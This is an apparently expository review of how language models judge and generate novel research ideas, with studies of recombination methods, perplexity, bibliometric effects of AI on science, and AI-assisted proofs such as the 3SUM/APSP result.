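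The models they tested gave reasons much like the reviewers' but often reached a different score. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) reports that six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, strongly favored middle scores on the same benchmark. Middle scores are fairly safe because only 243 of the ideas have a score of 1 or 5. A judge that always answered 3 would be off by 0.86 points on average, but it couldn't identify the rare idea that stands out.

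The scale is awkward for studying recombination because ideas that combine known approaches in new ways score a 3, "somewhat novel", while a 4 requires aspects that are absent from earlier work. Under a strict reading, Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome might earn only a 3, since both halves had already been published.

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested how much an LLM judge's verdict depends on how it is set up. They used reviews from ICLR 2026, which appeared after the judges' training data ended. According to *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, by Ai2, the institute behind the study, the benchmark has 154 highly novel human ideas, 145 less novel human ideas and 154 machine ideas. The highly novel ideas come from accepted papers in the top tenth of their area where reviewers praised the novelty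 and none disputed it. The less novel ones come from rejected papers in the bottom tenth where reviewers disputed the novelty and none praised it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the machine ideas from only the name of a research area.

The researchers assumed that every machine idea was less novel than the human ideas in the first group. To check this, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs, including 25 that the best judge had got wrong, without knowing which idea was which. The professor chose the human idea every time and considered none of the machine ideas novel. This doesn't contradict the 2024 ratings by Si and colleagues, because these human ideas came from some of the conference's best papers and the machine ideas were first attempts.

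In one test, six judges decided whether single ideas were novel enough for a top conference. The table gives their macro-F1 scores on the highly novel human ideas and the machine ideas together. Macro-F1 weights both groups equally, and a perfect judge scores 100. The usual prompt defines novelty and warns against giving credit for trivial changes.

| Judge | Usual prompt | Without the warning | Without any definition | Ideas rewritten as plans |
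|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.1 | 81.8 | 78.0 | 65.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.4 | 70.3 | 82.4 | 78.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 92.5 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.0 | 69.3 | 75.9 | 76.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.5 | 70.8 | 59.6 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.5 | 77.5 | 64.6 | 62.4 |

Removing the warning raised Sonnet 4.5's score by almost 13 points and lowered Opus 4.5's by eight, so a prompt tuned on one model could make another perform worse. Opus 4.6 was the best judge and its score stayed fairly steady, so a model may be able to judge single ideas well in cases this clear-cut. But the human ideas came from the conference's highest-rated papers, so a judge could do well by recognising general quality without recognising novelty.

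Comparisons between two ideas were much less stable. Telling a judge that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not could change its verdict on more than half of the pairs and shift its accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Accuracy occasionally fell below the 50% expected from guessing, but ties counted as errors, so a judge that declared many ties could also score that low. Opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right, so the instability is a problem whether or not the labels are correct.

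Looking up related papers and reasoning for longer helped little. Two systems built to evaluate novelty did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt. Developers who report that a new system generates more novel ideas often rely on judges of this kind. The problem also matters for the novelty scores in Anthropic's experiments with automated alignment researchers.

Training on experts' ratings looks more promising. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, on the scientists' preferences between pairs of hypotheses. On new pairs, it picked the one the scientist had rated more novel 69% of the time in biology and 64% in social science, while the best existing models of this type were close to chance. In a different task, judging which of two papers is better, two conference reviewers agree about 61% of the time. The trained model scores novelty, feasibility and probability separately,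 so a user could look for ideas that seem new even if scientists would consider them unlikely. But its novelty scores are based on scientists' first impressions, and in the experiment with 43 researchers, such impressions changed once someone had carried out the research.

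## A method built to find combinations that no research community would propose

Unusual ideas are easy to generate at random, and plausible ones are easy to get from a language model. Finding ideas that are both is harder. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Alien Science*, built a search for them within research on language models, publishing a first version in March and a much larger one in October. They call an idea "alien" if its parts fit together but no group of researchers would be likely to propose it. A language model still writes the proposals, but two small separate models choose what goes into them. (Two of the researchers co-founded Tiptree, a company that develops commercial tools of this kind.)

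### Splitting papers into idea atoms

The October version covers 16,068 papers from nine conferences, about half of them from 2025. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, condensed each paper into about two pages on its methods, then split the summary into short statements that make sense on their own. Many of the 82,255 statements expressed the same idea in different words, so a program grouped them by meaning into 273 clusters. Gemini wrote one description for each cluster, which the researchers call an idea atom. One atom is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into concepts a person can interpret. Another is representing source code as a graph.

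A paper contains 3.4 atoms on average, and an atom appears in about 198 papers. The atoms are therefore coarse, so two papers with quite different contributions can contain the same atoms. Choosing three atoms from 273 gives 3,353,896 possible combinations, few enough to score them all in under 15 minutes.

### Scoring coherence and availability

The coherence model learns to predict the next atom in a paper from the others, much as a language model predicts the next token. For a set S of k atoms, the score is

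C(S) = (1/k) × Σ log p(atomᵢ | the atoms before it)

The researchers average this over every possible order of the atoms. A high score means that the set is "coherent" only in the sense that it resembles the sets in real papers.

The availability model learns which atoms tend to go together in one researcher's work. It is trained to match two to four atoms from an author's papers with the rest of that author's atoms rather than another author's. It scores a new combination by comparing it with almost 40,000 author profiles and taking the median of the ten closest matches. Requiring several close matches prevents one prolific author with very broad interests from making a combination look available.

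The researchers tested this model on 2,779 authors whose first papers in the collection dated from 2025. For each author, they took three atoms that the author had used in separate papers but never together, and hid those atoms from the author's profile. The model ranked the author's own combination above another author's about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It has clearly learned something about what people are in a position to propose, but not much.

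Unavailability is availability with its sign reversed. The researchers standardise both scores, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and combine them:

F(S) = (1 − β) × C′(S) + β × U′(S)

C′ is standardised coherence, U′ is standardised unavailability, and β sets their relative weight. Suppose a familiar combination scores 3 for coherence and −1 for unavailability, while an unusual one scores 1 and 1.5. At β = 0.4 the familiar combination has the higher combined score, 1.4 to 1.2, but at β = 0.7 the unusual one does, 1.35 to 0.2.

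Artiles and colleagues chose 0.7 after AI judges compared ideas generated at different values of β, with about two-thirds of the weight on originality and one-third on coherence. At 0.7, the ideas averaged 3.44 for coherence on a five-level scale, barely above the 3.32 for random combinations. At 0.8, they fell below the random combinations' average. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote up all of these ideas, and a capable writer can probably make almost any three atoms seem to belong together.

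### An alien idea about personas

One published example starts with three atoms. The first is a set of methods for turning discrete word choices into continuous quantities, so that a program can improve them in small steps. The second is a set of closely related methods for making discrete choices inside a neural network. The third is work on giving artificial characters stable psychological traits.

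The resulting proposal addresses models' tendency to drift out of character and back to a generic assistant. It would represent a character's words, active memories and style of thinking as continuous quantities and adjust them to fit a target personality. Researchers would then check the result with psychological questionnaires designed for people.

This is a sensible idea, but less strange than "alien" suggests. Two of the atoms are nearly the same technique, so the proposal mostly applies a known tool to a distant problem. It is also a bridge idea, as almost any idea made by joining three given atoms will be. The method therefore replaces common bridge ideas with rarer ones, without correcting the excess of bridge ideas that Chen and colleagues found in models. It also has no step for finding an accepted idea that ought to be replaced.

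### Three hundred ideas from each source

For comparison, Artiles and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both strong models at the time, the full list of atoms and asked for combinations that were novel and feasible. Each model chose 300 combinations in separate conversations and another 300 in a single conversation, where it could see its earlier choices. In the table, the effective number of ideas would be 300 if no two shared an atom and 1 if all were identical. A near-duplicate shares at least two of its three atoms with another idea in the set.

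| Source of 300 ideas | Effective number of ideas | Ideas with a near-duplicate | Atoms used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 250.4 | 8.0% | 266 |
| Alien method | 225.2 | 51.3% | 251 |
| Claude, one conversation | 197.9 | 81.7% | 235 |
| Gemini, one conversation | 182.7 | 94.0% | 120 |
| Gemini, separate conversations | 97.4 | 94.0% | 118 |
| Claude, separate conversations | 56.5 | 96.3% | 85 |

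In separate conversations, Claude put sparse autoencoders in 43% of its combinations, and its ten most common atoms appeared in 96% of them. The alien method's most common atom appeared in under 7%. Changing how ideas are selected can thus largely overcome a model's habit of choosing the same few, without retraining the model.

Prompting Claude to produce a whole set of answers in one conversation achieves much of the same gain in variety with less effort. The alien set is four times as varied as Claude's separate answers, but only 14% more varied than the single-conversation set. The researchers point out that this prompt works because 273 descriptions fit into one request. But a map of AI research as a whole would need about 30,000 atoms.

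Choosing atoms at random gave the most varied combinations, but on average they were more available than the alien ones. So many groups study language models that three atoms picked at random often fall within some group's expertise. Adding randomness, for instance by raising a model's temperature, would therefore be a poor way to find combinations that everyone has overlooked.

### Ratings before and after experiments

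Ten paid raters with postgraduate degrees in machine learning or computer science each read four ideas, one from each source, without knowing which was which. On a five-point scale of overall quality, the alien ideas and Claude's tied at 4.03, followed by random combinations at 3.75 and Gemini's at 3.68. The alien ideas averaged 3.90 for novelty and Claude's 3.80, with standard errors of almost 0.3. Ten ideas per source are too few to show that people find the alien ideas more novel.

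OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged pairs of ideas from a larger sample of 50 per source. The alien ideas won 55.6% of their comparisons, Gemini's 54.4%, Claude's 48.9% and the random ones 41.1%. When the researchers kept only the half of each set that had won most often and repeated the comparisons, the alien ideas won 72.2% and Claude's 27.8%. But the researchers had instructed GPT-5.5 to prefer plausible ideas that the research community was less likely to propose, which is what the alien method selects for. AI judgments of which of two ideas is more novel are also unstable, as Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues showed.

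The researchers then had an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out small experiments on ten ideas from each source and write reports, which GPT-5.5 ranked. On a scale where 1 is best, the alien reports averaged 0.633, Claude's 0.574, Gemini's 0.495 and the random ones 0.295. The alien set supplied three of the top five reports, but its median rank was 14.5 and Claude's was 14.0, so the two sets ranked similarly overall. To check GPT-5.5's judgments, 50 people with relevant training compared ten pairs of reports, with five people assigned to each pair. GPT-5.5's choices matched theirs 68% of the time, and their choices matched one another's 58% of the time.

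The random combinations' drop in ranking is more informative. Human raters had scored them slightly above Gemini's ideas as proposals, but they came last after the experiments, and two of the ten never led to a report. Coherence seems to matter more to someone carrying out an idea than to someone reading about it, much as Si and colleagues found when 43 researchers carried out ideas.

The experiments also narrowed some of the ideas. Only two of Claude's ten proposals used sparse autoencoders or similar interpretability tools, but eight of its ten reports did. None of the alien proposals or reports used them. An agent can evidently return to a familiar method while working on an idea, so variety can be lost during the experiments as well as in the choice of starting idea.

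### Could the method have predicted the papers of 2025?

To test the system without judges, Artiles and colleagues rebuilt it using only papers from before 2025, which gave 191 atoms and 1,143,135 possible combinations of three. They ranked all the combinations and counted how many of the 2,424 distinct ones that appeared in 2025 papers were in the top 10,000. A random list of 10,000 would contain about 21. Ranking by coherence alone (β = 0) recovered 762, or 35.9 times as many.

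The published counts allow a breakdown by how new each combination was:

| Combination in a 2025 paper | Number | Recovered at β = 0 | Compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier paper had exactly these three atoms | 299 | 299 | 114 times |
| An earlier paper had these three and others | 714 | 434 | 69 times |
| No earlier paper had all three | 1,411 | 29 | 2.35 times |
| All | 2,424 | 762 | 35.9 times |

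About 96% of the successes were combinations that had already appeared in some paper. The figure of 35.9 mostly reflects how often a field reuses the same combinations, which a model trained on its past papers can easily learn.

Giving unavailability some weight helped the method recover strictly novel combinations, those in the third row. At β = 0.4 the list recovered 40 of them, 3.24 times the 12.3 expected by chance, while total recoveries fell to 453. The ratios 35.9 and 3.24 therefore come from different settings as well as different targets, but the contrast is just as stark at β = 0 alone. Forty recoveries are far too many to attribute to chance, but they make up one in 250 of the combinations on the list, and the method missed the other 1,371 strictly novel combinations.

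At β = 0.7, the setting that produced the ideas in the ratings and experiments, the list recovered only ten combinations of any kind, about half as many as expected by chance. The ideas might be bad, or the method might equally be working, since an idea that a community wouldn't propose shouldn't appear in its papers a year later. Checking against future papers can't distinguish between these explanations, and it is less informative the more alien an idea is.

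A successful match is good evidence that a combination is plausible, because somebody found it worth working on and reviewers accepted the paper. But the test counts a minor paper and a breakthrough equally, so a match doesn't show that the paper mattered.

The researchers' best example of a recovered paper also shows how coarse the atoms are. *Judge Decoding*, which presents a way to make models generate text faster, was chosen for a talk at the 2025 ICLR conference, and a reviewer praised its novelty. Its combination rose from rank 1,489 at β = 0 to first place at β = 0.5. At that setting, the top 1,000 included 27 combinations from 2025 papers, and 26 of them exactly matched an earlier paper's combination. The exception, at rank 340, came from a study of emotion across cultures, so an earlier paper must have had the same three atoms as *Judge Decoding*. The list of atoms therefore doesn't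 show what the reviewer found new, and a reference list wouldn't either.

A combination may have low availability because researchers overlooked it, or because they tried it, failed and published nothing. Artiles and colleagues add that a community may avoid some combinations for ethical or safety reasons, and that their score doesn't distinguish these from overlooked ones. They recommend a separate safety analysis before anyone applies the method to fields whose results could be misused.

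### Perplexity as a measure of surprise

Language models can also help find unusual ideas that people have already published. *A Content-Based Novelty Measure for Scholarly Publications* (Wang, 2024) proposed measuring a paper's novelty by how hard its text is for a language model to predict. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (Zhang and Evans, 2025) tested a measure of this kind on the abstracts of about two million papers. The study used five fairly small open models, and each scored only papers published after its training data ended, so that it could not have memorised them.

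Perplexity is the exponential of the average penalty that models minimise in training:

PPL = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | the tokens before it))

Here t is the number of tokens in the text. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/9, the perplexity is 9, as if each token were one of nine equally likely options. Research articles average close to 9 under Llama-3-8B, one of the five models. Eleven scientists nominated 33 papers that had surprised them, and these averaged 13.2.

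Because perplexity is an average, one unexpected connection has little effect on it. In a paper on how liquids turn into glass, the model gave the first part of the word "distortions" a probability of about two in a million. In an otherwise ordinary abstract of 250 tokens, a single token that improbable would raise the perplexity from 9 to only about 9.4. A high score usually requires unusual language throughout the abstract, which can come from an unusual idea or from odd writing. To test the effect of wording, Zhang and Evans replaced up to ten words per abstract with synonyms. The scores moved by less than half a standard deviation, so wording matters somewhat but doesn't seem to be the main factor.

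In the natural and social sciences, papers with high perplexity were more common in both the most and the least prestigious journals. In the arts and humanities, they were less common in top journals. Award-winning papers at AI conferences had higher perplexity than the rest, but so did retracted papers in the journal data. High perplexity is therefore a reasonable sign that a paper deserves a closer look, but it doesn't reliably show that the paper is good.

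The study's title overstates what its data can show. The main set of papers dates from 2023 or later, too recent to show lasting influence, and within top journals, papers with high perplexity have had fewer citations so far. This is consistent with the slow start that Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found for novel papers, but also with papers that never become widely cited.

The coherence score in the alien method is the negative logarithm of perplexity, calculated over atoms instead of words. So Artiles and colleagues favour combinations with low perplexity, while Zhang and Evans treat high perplexity as a promising sign. Both choices make sense because authors and reviewers have already filtered published papers, but nobody has filtered the combinations a program has just generated.

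Surprise also depends on the audience. Evans, Petroff and King (2026), in *Advancing science by designing for surprise*, imagine two dissertations with identical findings, one written for a subfield that expects them and the other for readers who don't. Perplexity compares a paper with all of a model's training data at once, whereas a score based on author profiles could in principle show which community would find an idea unfamiliar. Artiles and colleagues use their score to find ideas unfamiliar to every community.

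### Learning from recombinations that researchers describe

In *CHIMERA*, Sternlicht and Hope (2026) collected examples of recombination for models to learn from. They trained a language model to find abstracts that explicitly describe combining ideas, then ran it on AI papers from 2019 to 2024. It extracted 28,164 recombinations of two kinds. In a blend, researchers merge concepts into one approach, such as combining deep learning with archaeological knowledge to date bronzes. In an inspiration, they apply an idea from one problem to another, as when a team used the way dogs herd sheep as a model for robots exploring unknown terrain.

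Only 9.6% of blends crossed between fields, compared with 54.1% of inspirations. People mostly merge methods from within one field, but they look to other fields more often when they want an analogy. Chen and colleagues' comparison of human and machine ideas didn't separate these two kinds of connection, but the models' frequent use of "integrate" sounds much more like blending.

Sternlicht and Hope then trained small text-matching models to predict the missing part of a recombination from the other part and a description of the problem. On later papers, training improved the median rank of the real answer from 1,305 to 194 in the best model. Five researchers ranked suggestions for 100 problems by how helpful they were in prompting interesting ideas. They ranked the trained system's suggestions close to the real papers' answers and ahead of GPT-4o's suggestions.

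Learning from past recombinations can make a system's suggestions more useful, but it rewards the system for choosing what researchers went on to choose. The alien method would score many of those choices lower for being too available to researchers. The cross-field inspirations are probably the most valuable part of the collection for anyone who wants unusual combinations, but they make up only 18% of it.

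## What published papers show since scientists began using AI

Published papers are a different kind of evidence because they report ideas that scientists chose and carried out. Papers that use AI tend to combine more unusual sources than other papers, yet as a group they cover a narrower range of topics. Both can be true because a paper's novelty score barely reflects how many other papers are doing the same thing. However, most of the AI in the largest studies is older machine learning, so these studies provide little evidence about ideas from language models.

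### A million papers with and without AI

In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) compared 697,551 papers that used AI with a random sample of 430,165 that did not, all from 2004 to 2024. They identified the AI papers from titles and abstracts and left out papers that discussed AI without using it.

To score reference lists, they used a measure that Lee, Walsh and Wang introduced in 2015. It is a simpler relative of the z-score. Pelletier and Wirtz (2022), in *Novelpy*, describe the software that computes it:

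commonness = (observed count × N) / (kᵢ × kⱼ)

The commonness of a pair of journals is the number of times they appear together in one year's reference lists, divided by the number expected by chance. The expected number is kᵢkⱼ/N, where kᵢ and kⱼ are the numbers of pairs that include each journal and N is the number of all pairs. A paper's novelty is the negative logarithm of the 10th-percentile commonness among its journal pairs.

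This method doesn't require scrambled networks, but it ignores the ages of the references. It also measures how often a pairing occurs relative to chance, whereas a z-score grows with the number of citations involved. *Tetrahedron* and *Experientia* had a z-score of 21.55 for 1980, but they occurred together only about 1.8 times as often as expected by chance.

Ding and colleagues also checked whether a paper's title or abstract introduced a new phrase, one that no earlier paper had used and at least one other paper reused. They divided the AI papers into three modes. Tool papers apply an existing AI model to a problem, adaptation papers modify a model to suit the problem, and foundational papers develop AI methods. The adjusted columns show the difference from non-AI papers in percentage points, after allowing for year, field, team size and similar factors.

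| Type of paper | Top tenth of field for novel references | Adjusted difference | Introduces a new phrase | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 9.6% | – | 22.4% | – |
| Tool | 27.0% | +19.1 | 17.9% | +2.3 |
| Adaptation | 17.0% | +12.0 | 23.4% | +10.2 |
| Foundational | 15.2% | +10.3 | 23.4% | +7.3 |

Papers that use AI as a tool show the most recombination and the fewest new concepts. They introduce new phrases less often than papers without AI before adjustment, and slightly more often after it. One possible reason for the lower unadjusted rate is that the AI papers are probably more recent on average, so researchers have had less time to reuse their phrases.

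The study's headline result concerns creativity, which Ding and colleagues define as the average of a paper's percentile ranks for novelty and citations. According to their abstract, AI papers are 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to reach the top tenth. (The main results table gives 4.9 to 11.6, depending on the type of novelty and the years of citations.)

Much of the advantage in recombination may be automatic. A paper that applies computer vision to cell biology has to cite both computer science and biology, so its references will include unusual pairs of journals even if the idea is routine. Ding and colleagues concede that this may explain the result for tool papers "partly (perhaps even largely)". When they excluded computer science, tool papers also no longer scored higher than adaptation papers on the creativity measure that uses references.

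The comparison is observational, and capable or well-funded groups may be more likely to use AI. The method detects only AI that appears in the research itself, so it misses scientists who used a chatbot to find an idea or write the paper.

### A narrower range of topics

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. About 311,000 of them used AI, most often older methods such as neural networks for images. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior team members who used AI became project leaders 1.37 years earlier than those who didn't.

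Hao and colleagues converted each paper's title and abstract into a vector to compare the range of topics. They drew 1,000 papers that used AI from a field at random, found the centre of the group and measured the distance to the paper furthest from it. They did the same for 1,000 papers that didn't use AI, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median distance was 4.63% shorter for papers that used AI. The gap appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

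This test compares two groups of papers and doesn't track science over time, so it doesn't show that science has shrunk, even though the word "contract" in the title suggests it has. AI papers make up only 0.75% of the total. They also share a vocabulary, which might make them look narrow, and the same might be true of papers that share any other method. Comparing them with papers that all use electron microscopy, for example, would show how much of the gap is specific to AI.

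Hao and colleagues found that research using AI concentrates where data are plentiful. AI that supplies missing data could instead draw research to areas where data were scarce, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, seems to have done this. Hill and Stein (2026) found in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that after AlphaFold's release, basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on those with known structures.

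Keyword use in computer science papers has become more uneven since 2017. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) took the ten most distinctive keywords from each of 7.2 million abstracts published between 1990 and 2025. For each year, they calculated the keywords' Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every keyword is equally common and close to 1 if a few account for nearly all uses. The coefficient stayed nearly flat until 2017, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025.

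Researchers were also moving into AI. Lu and colleagues divided computer science into AI, systems and theory, and recorded 918,862 moves between them, of which 53.81% ended in AI. AI's size may explain part of that share, since it produced 40% of the field's papers in 2017 and over 55% in 2025. But at most 46.19% of the moves were out of AI, so at least 70,000 more moves went into AI than out of it.

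The break in 2017 coincides with the invention of the transformer and came five years before ChatGPT, so it can't have started with researchers taking ideas from chatbots. More likely, they crowded into a subject that had begun to produce results. A higher Gini coefficient doesn't necessarily mean that topics disappeared, because it can also rise when a field adds many rare ones. Lu and colleagues found that the share of new ideas, measured by new nouns in abstracts, jumped after the transformer appeared and then declined.

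### Ten papers with the same unusual pairing

Novel papers can form a narrow literature. Suppose ten papers each cite one article from an AI journal and one from a cell biology journal. No other paper that year pairs the two journals, though 20 such pairings would be expected by chance. The pairing's commonness is 10/20, or 0.5. If this pairing determines each paper's score, all ten have a novelty of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69.

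In a second literature, ten papers make ten different pairings. Each pairing occurs once, when two would be expected by chance, so the commonness is again 0.5 and every paper again scores 0.69. Average novelty is the same in both literatures, even though the first contains only one connection between fields and the second contains ten. The entropy of the pairings reflects this difference, at 0 bits in the first literature and log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, in the second.

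The novelty score falls as a pairing becomes more common. In the first literature, the pairing would have scored 3.0 if one paper had made it and −0.69, which is conventional, if 40 papers had. Pairings of heavily cited journals become conventional only after a great many papers make them. In 1980, the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* was paired with *Life Sciences* 469 times, and the pairing was still atypical.

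Something similar may be happening in the natural sciences. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers as a whole cover a narrower range of topics than other papers, but the papers citing an AI paper cover a range 3.46% wider than those citing other work. Papers that cite the same AI paper are also 22% less likely to cite one another. This suggests that many groups apply the same popular method to their own subjects without building on one another's results, in which case each of their papers could look like an unusual combination of ideas.

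Scoring a language model's ideas one at a time would also miss repetition. If the model suggested the same link between two fields in a thousand conversations, a judge who saw only one of the suggestions might reasonably call it new.

### Grant proposals written with language models

Grant proposals give more direct evidence about language models. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses confidential proposals from two American universities, including rejected ones. About 4,100 went to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, and 1,600 to the National Science Foundation (NSF). The study also includes about 131,000 public awards from the two agencies.

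Researchers estimated how much of each abstract a language model had written or revised from its word frequencies. They compared these with the word frequencies of abstracts from 2021 and of versions rewritten by GPT-3.5. To measure distinctiveness, they calculated each abstract's average distance in meaning from everything the same agency had funded the year before, then ranked it against other abstracts from its own year. They compared investigators only with themselves, which rules out the explanation that less original people use language models more.

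When investigators went from low to high use of language models (from the 25th to the 75th percentile), their NIH awards ranked about four percentile points lower for distinctiveness, and their NSF awards about five points lower. The same increase in use was associated with about a four-percentage-point higher chance of NIH funding, but no detectable difference in the chance of NSF funding. NIH awards with more model-written text also led to about 5% more papers, with no clear increase in highly cited ones.

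Smoother wording probably doesn't explain the fall in distinctiveness, because having GPT-3.5 rewrite the 2021 abstracts barely changed their scores. But investigators may use language models mostly for their safer proposals, in which case the models wouldn't be making the ideas more ordinary, so Qian and colleagues describe their results as correlations. A shift of four or five places in a hundred is modest, although it could add up across a whole agency, especially if reviewers reward less distinctive proposals.

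The text of papers has become more repetitive too. In *More of the same?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) searched over 26,000 papers in eight fields for passages that closely resembled work from the previous five years. They compared each paper with a sample of fixed size, so that the growth of the literature couldn't create extra matches. The share of text that matched earlier work rose from an average of 0.43% in 2015–2020 to 1.34% in 2025. The rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT, so language models can't be the whole cause. The study mainly measured similarity between passages, not whether they shared an idea, but the number of passage pairs that stated the same scientific idea also grew.

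Reference lists, however, seem to become more varied when authors use language models. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues found in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) that authors who adopted language models became 11.9% more likely to cite books, and that the work they cited had slightly fewer citations than the work they had cited before. This is surprising because models favour famous papers when they choose references on their own. Perhaps authors use models to search more widely, then decide for themselves what to cite. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) also reports more varied references in papers written with a model's help, but cautions that some may have little to do with the argument. Authors could therefore be reading more widely while proposing more conventional projects, but these studies don't follow the same people from their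 reading to their proposals.

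## Discoveries made with AI that could be checked

Citation records take years to show whether an idea was good, but in mathematics the answer can come much sooner, because a proof is either right or wrong and a computer can often check it. AI systems solved many famous problems in 2026, so they can produce breakthroughs, but it is less clear that they did so by combining ideas in unusual ways. Where mathematicians have traced the key idea, some solutions used methods from a distant field, but one of the year's biggest surprises came from techniques that specialists already knew well.

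### Two problems that seemed stuck

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list −7, −2, 1, 4, 9, for example, −7, −2 and 9 do. Testing every triple in a list of n numbers takes about n³ steps. A faster method sorts the list and then, for each number, looks for a matching pair in a single pass, which takes about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network, such as the towns on a road map. The textbook method takes about n³ steps for n points.

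For decades nobody could lower either exponent. Computer scientists came to believe that nobody ever would, and used these two beliefs, known as the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, to argue that many other problems were hard too. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reproduces a draft from two years earlier that calls both hypotheses widely believed. Its first reason is that many people had tried and failed, which the author admits isn't mathematical evidence.

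*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses with algorithms that take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP. These algorithms save no time in practice. For a list of a million numbers, n² is only about 1% larger than n^1.9992, and the list would need roughly 10^376 numbers before n² was twice as large. The formulas also leave out enormous constant factors. But the hypotheses ruled out any improvement of this kind, however small, and the same technique gives faster algorithms for many related problems.

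### Following only the useful branches

Much of the proof consists of earlier reductions, which are methods for turning one problem into another. Researchers had shown that a fast algorithm for a certain problem about triangles in networks would also give fast algorithms for 3SUM and APSP. They took this as evidence that the triangle problem was hard. Once someone found a fast algorithm for a suitable version of the triangle problem, the same reductions produced the new algorithms.

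In that version, a network has two large groups of N points and a small middle group of D points. The task is to take a list of pairs, each with one point from each large group, and decide for every pair whether some middle point is linked to both. If two matrices of zeros and ones record the links, one entry of their product gives the answer for each pair. The list contains at most N²/√D pairs, so most entries of the product aren't needed.

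One obvious method computes the needed entries one at a time, at a cost of about N²√D steps. The other computes the whole product with an algorithm that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which takes roughly N² steps for matrices of this shape. The new algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063. If D is 10,000, only one entry in 100 is needed, and the three costs are 100N², N² and 0.56N², ignoring constants. (The bound also requires N to be at least D^18, which is 10^72 in this example.)

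Coppersmith's algorithm builds on an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. It repeatedly breaks a large multiplication into smaller ones, so the work branches like a tree. The new idea is to follow only the branches that lead to a needed entry. This would save little with most known methods of matrix multiplication. With Schönhage's identity, each entry needs one final branch that no other entry uses, but shares all its others with many entries, so the needed entries require only a small part of the tree.

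This is a new use of methods within a field, and those methods were already closely connected. The previous fastest method for APSP, from 2018, used the first of two algorithms in Coppersmith's 1982 paper, and the new proof uses the second. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) lists nine references, all to work on algorithms and complexity theory. Scored by journal pairs, this list would probably count as conventional, as Turing's 1936 paper did.

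### What the model and the authors supplied

The discovery began when an Anthropic employee used an internal research model, a version of Claude, to investigate open problems in the theory of cryptography. One problem concerned constructions that are secure only if a particular network problem is hard. The model's task was to verify and improve these constructions, but it instead found the new algorithm, which undermines the assumption that the network problem is hard. The model produced 16 million tokens during the session without human input.

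Anthropic then shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams, specialists in the area. They simplified the proof, replaced a reduction the model had invented with published ones, added many missing citations and removed the need for random choices. They also extended the result to a data structure that answers queries one at a time, and used it to refute parts of three further conjectures. An Anthropic model later checked the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof.

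Although language models seldom propose replacing an accepted method, here one overturned an assumption built into its task. A single success doesn't change the general pattern, but it shows that a model can depart from it, at least when a proof can settle the question.

The idea was also closer to existing work than the result suggests. Vassilevska Williams had been convinced for years that the three related conjectures, published in 2019, were false, and had told her students about an approach that would refute them, the same one Claude later used. She tried it on one family of matrix identities, and her student Shyan Akmal tried several more, without success. Akmal's notes had been untouched since March 2023.

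After reading Claude's proof, she gave those notes to two publicly available models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, along with Coppersmith's paper and the paper that stated the conjectures. Each model refuted the conjectures in under half an hour. After a second prompt, each found the fast triangle algorithm, which was enough to refute the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses. Without the notes, neither model completed the first step in three tries.

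She concluded that her group had been about an hour of Claude's time away from the result. That is plausible, but she ran each model only once with the notes. The three failures without them are weak evidence, because a model that succeeded 60% of the time would still fail three times in a row about once in 16. The internal model also reached the idea without the notes. Still, this was clearly not an "alien" idea in the sense of Artiles and colleagues. A researcher in the field had already proposed it, but nobody had tried it on the right identity.

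### Number theory applied to points in the plane

The disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős is a better example of importing an idea from a distant field. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number can grow only slightly faster than n. In 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) presents a simplified version of the proof and comments from mathematicians who studied it.

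Points in a plane can be treated as complex numbers, and two points are one unit apart when their difference has magnitude 1. The construction therefore starts with many numbers of magnitude 1, taken from number fields, which are systems of numbers that extend the ordinary fractions. The argument needs larger and larger fields, but the number of unit distances falls as a quantity called the root discriminant rises. So the proof uses an infinite class field tower, a sequence of ever larger fields whose root discriminants stay bounded.

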